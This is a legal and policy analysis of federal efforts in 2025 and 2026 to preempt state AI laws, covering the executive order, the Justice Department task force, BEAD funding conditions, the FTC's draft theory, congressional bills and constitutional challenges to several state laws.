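Congress can preempt a state law by passing a statute, either expressly or by implication, for example if nobody could obey both laws. A federal agency can preempt state law with a regulation, but only on subjects that Congress has put under its authority. A court can also strike down a state law because it violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

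A federal appeals court applied the limit on agencies in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). It let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repeal most of its net neutrality rules, but did not let it forbid states to write their own, because the commission had given up its authority over the subject.

### The order of December 11, 2025 and its results

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), criticizes state laws for creating 50 different sets of rules, pushing "ideological bias" into models and regulating beyond state borders. The table shows what Trump told each agency to do.

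| Instruction | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: form a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10 | Formed on January 9 |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Apparently not published |
| Commerce Department: bar states on that list from some broadband money | March 11 | Apparently not done |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law preempts state laws that alter AI's "truthful outputs" | March 11 | Draft issued for comment on July 1 |
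| FCC: consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Apparently not started |
| White House advisers: recommend a preemption law to Congress | No date | Published on March 20 |

#### The task force

xAI sued Colorado on April 9 over the state's 2024 AI Act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court order blocking enforcement followed within three days. A commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026), counts this as the task force's first victory, whereas Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on the suits.

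Both descriptions can be right, because when a state has already accepted a pause, a judge can order it without deciding whether the law is constitutional. That also means the department won no precedent it could use against Illinois.

In August, the department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). A statement of interest gives the federal government's view in someone else's case. In both cases, the department supported a company that had already sued. According to the WLF commentary, the department will probably have more trouble with cases it brings alone.

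The department set up another AI task force in November. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that this group coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. It therefore appears to be separate from the task force that challenges state laws.

#### The Commerce list and the broadband money

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported in April 2026 that the Commerce Department had produced neither the list nor the funding rules. The list was still missing on June 22, according to WLF, and Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's preemption efforts does not mention one.

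The funding threat concerns the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42 billion fund for extending internet service. About $21 billion remained after the first round of proposals, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Trump told the department to make states with listed laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for "non-deployment" money, which pays for things other than building networks.

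On September 3, the agency that runs BEAD announced another construction round and left other uses of the money for later guidance. Six senators, including one each from New Hampshire and Nevada, then asked for that guidance (Keith (2026), *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). California disputed the conditions on its BEAD money in November, but over net neutrality and telephone service (Neenan (2026), *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). No state seems to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law.

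If the department did impose the condition, a state would have good grounds to sue. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but Congress had written that condition itself, and drunk driving is obviously connected to highways. Broadband has a much weaker connection to a rule on hiring software. Trump tried to establish a connection by requiring the department's notice to describe how differing AI laws threaten the broadband program.

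The order also directs agencies to consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants. A state that had already passed a disfavored law could then keep its grant by promising not to enforce the law during the grant period. Such a promise could weaken a law like TRAIGA without a court ruling against it.

#### The FTC's theory

The FTC argues in its draft that the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that makes a company change an AI model's truthful answer, because such a law requires deception. The commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on the draft. It used Colorado's act as its example, although Colorado had already repealed the act (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

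The theory fits Illinois's AI amendment badly, even though the amendment would be the next obvious target because it makes employers liable for discriminatory effects. The amendment regulates how employers treat workers, not what AI models output. An employer doesn't deceive anyone when it stops penalizing applicants for gaps in their employment history. A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation, so the FTC would still have to persuade a judge.

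#### The exceptions, and the states left alone so far

The order directs White House advisers not to propose that Congress preempt lawful state rules on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Those exceptions do not bind the task force, so New Hampshire's chatbot law is safer from the bill the White House wants than from a federal lawsuit. ZwillGen describes the child safety exception more broadly, as an explicit carve-out from the preemption efforts.

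The order names only Colorado, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* points out. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued Texas, Illinois, New Hampshire or Nevada over their January laws, and without a Commerce list there is no official finding against them. Commerce could list TRAIGA favorably, since the order lets it identify state laws that promote innovation.

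### Texas above and below

In his signing message for TRAIGA, Governor Abbott told state agencies to protect their federal funds if Congress passed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, so that condition was never met.

The governor's instruction doesn't clearly cover the December order, because the order is not an act of Congress. A governor also cannot suspend a statute by attaching a message to it. The attorney general, who enforces TRAIGA, is elected separately and does not take orders from the governor. The message matters more to agencies such as the Department of Information Resources, which runs the sandbox, because they would know which side the governor favored if the federal government threatened their grants.

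Section 552.003 of TRAIGA overrides ordinances, resolutions, rules and other regulations that cities, counties and other political subdivisions adopt on the use of AI. This leaves local governments less room to set their own rules than Texas might want the federal government to leave states. Texas needs no special power to override local rules, because its cities get their authority from the state.

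Houston therefore cannot adopt a rule like New York City's, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, even though TRAIGA has no audit rule. A city also could not ban AI software that sets apartment rents. It is less clear whether a city may restrict its own employees' use of chatbots. Such a policy is literally a rule on the use of AI, but the city could argue that managing its staff is not regulation. A court would probably agree, since otherwise a police chief could not forbid officers to write reports with ChatGPT.

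### Preemption bills in Congress

In March, the White House recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard." Congress had not enacted one by early December 2026. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in September that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms dealt with electricity costs.

WLF describes several competing bills, including a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would preempt state laws that conflict with it. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would instead have a federal AI center help agencies develop voluntary standards. WLF expects that bill to displace state laws by implication, but this seems doubtful, because a company can follow both a voluntary federal standard and a mandatory state one.

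The leading House proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years and required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). But a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue.

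Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and state purchasing rules.

Most of the January laws outside California would survive that bill. Illinois regulates employers that use AI, New Hampshire protects minors, and Nevada regulates campaigns. TRAIGA's bans apply to developers, but not in the three areas the bill covers. California's SB 53 is the law most likely to be preempted because it deals with all three. Because the bill uses the word "new," California could still argue that SB 53's duties are old ones. AB 2013 might survive because a description of training data is not obviously about risk.

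On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Any provisions of SB 53 that were stricter than the federal law would stay in force. Companies would gain less from such a federal law because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that Trump can still veto what they pass. A bill that overrides many state protections would have trouble passing Congress, and one that adds heavy federal duties would risk a veto.

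### Constitutional objections

Companies and individuals don't need the task force to challenge a state law. Each of the main constitutional arguments threatens a different one.

#### Free speech: Nevada's election labels

Nevada's AB 73 requires campaigns to add words to political ads, which the First Amendment strongly protects. The state's best precedent for defending the law is *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). That decision freed corporations to spend money on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld a requirement that political ads identify who paid for them.

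A campaign could reply that a sponsor's name is neutral, while "This image has been manipulated" makes the ad sound dishonest. It could also cite *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a trial judge ruled against California's much broader restrictions on election deepfakes. That decision does not bind courts in Nevada, but a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for both states, would bind federal judges there.

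AB 73 looks likely to survive a constitutional challenge when applied to a realistic fake of a candidate confessing to a crime, but much less likely to survive one when applied to an obvious joke in a campaign video. No one appears to have sued over the law yet. A judge could block its use against such jokes without striking down the whole law.

#### Free speech: New Hampshire's chatbot law

New Hampshire's HB 143 punishes encouragement, which is usually speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The word "imminently" in HB 143 helps the state meet that test for drugs or violence, but less so for suicide, which is not a crime.

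A Minnesota case illustrates the constitutional risk to New Hampshire's law. William Melchert-Dinkel had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. In 2014, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on assisting suicide but struck down its bans on encouraging and advising it. However, his victims were adults, and courts give states more room to protect children. The decision also doesn't bind New Hampshire courts.

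Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of a Florida teenager who killed himself, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to hold at that early stage that they do. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will decide the question in that case. No court appears to have ruled on HB 143. Because the law applies only to operators who know the intent behind a communication, a company would struggle to show that it threatens ordinary conversation.

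#### Interstate commerce: Texas's long reach

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has not legislated. Lawyers call this rule the dormant commerce clause. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the order points the task force toward it.

TRAIGA is open to constitutional challenge because it covers anyone whose product Texans use, wherever they are based. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which is the leading case and still controls, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices rejected the idea that a law is invalid merely because it changes how people in other states do business.

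TRAIGA treats Texas and out-of-state companies alike, and neither has a legitimate business in building chatbots to encourage suicide. A challenger would have a stronger argument in the unusual case where Texas punished a company for a system it runs only in Canada. A literal reading might allow this because the act applies to any company that advertises in Texas. A judge would probably avoid the problem by limiting the act to systems with some effect in Texas.

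#### Compelled disclosure: California's AB 2013

A state can require businesses to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). That case concerned advertising, and courts disagree about how far the rule extends. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies explain how they define hate speech and misinformation, because the explanations revealed the companies' opinions on controversial subjects.

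xAI sued over AB 2013 at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI had not identified a dataset or method distinctive enough to count as a secret. The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win with better evidence.

California has the better argument on speech, since the number of items in a dataset is a fact, not an opinion. The trade secret claim is harder to judge. The summaries companies have posted so far reveal little that a competitor could use. If California required more detail, the disclosures would be more useful to authors and artists, but xAI's case would also be stronger.

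### Whether obeying one law breaks another

Laws can differ without making it impossible to obey them all, although opponents of state regulation often describe the state laws as conflicting and the order refers to "50 discordant" standards. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), California had banned avocados with less than 8% oil, while federal officials judged ripeness by picking date and size. The Supreme Court found no direct conflict because growers could leave the fruit on the tree until it met both tests.

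None of the January laws seems to require what another forbids. A campaign that runs the same altered video in Nevada and California can show both states' labels, though they will cover some of the picture. A chatbot company can satisfy California's crisis protocol without doing anything that New Hampshire or Texas prohibits. Texas's exemptions for biometric data allow certain practices but don't require them, so a company that follows a stricter state's rules elsewhere doesn't break Texas law.

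The laws come closest to a real conflict in hiring. An employer that added points to women's scores to reduce its legal risk in Illinois would be discriminating intentionally under Title VII and, in Texas, under section 552.056. But Illinois does not require extra points, and the employer can change its hiring tool or stop using it.

### One national rule or many state laws

The better argument for a national rule is the cost of complying with many state laws. The Office of Rep. Gabe Evans warned in a letter to the Commerce Department that a patchwork of state rules threatens American leadership in AI, and the order claims that start-ups suffer most. That is plausible because much of the cost is fixed. If a lawyer charges $5,000 per state to check a chatbot for compliance, checking it in twelve states costs $60,000, whether the product has a thousand users or ten million.

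The state laws that took effect in January 2026 impose modest compliance costs, because few of them require small developers to file anything. Those costs grow as more states pass chatbot laws with different definitions and deadlines. Uncertainty about preemption adds to them, since a company can't safely ignore a state law that the federal government might override.

Supporters of state laws reply that without them there would currently be no law, because Congress has not written a replacement. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). That request does not commit them to giving up their states' laws.

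States can also correct their mistakes. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before any company had to comply, and legislators elsewhere have turned to narrower bills after governors rejected broad ones (Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). But other states may learn less from these laws than the laws' supporters hope, because Texas doesn't have to publish its TRAIGA notices and Illinois has no system for counting employers that tell workers about AI.

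There is a good case for regulating frontier models with one national rule at least as strong as SB 53, because developers train each model once and release it everywhere. The case is weaker for hiring, elections and chatbots used by children, because states have long had different rules on employment, campaigns and child welfare, and companies already adapt to them.
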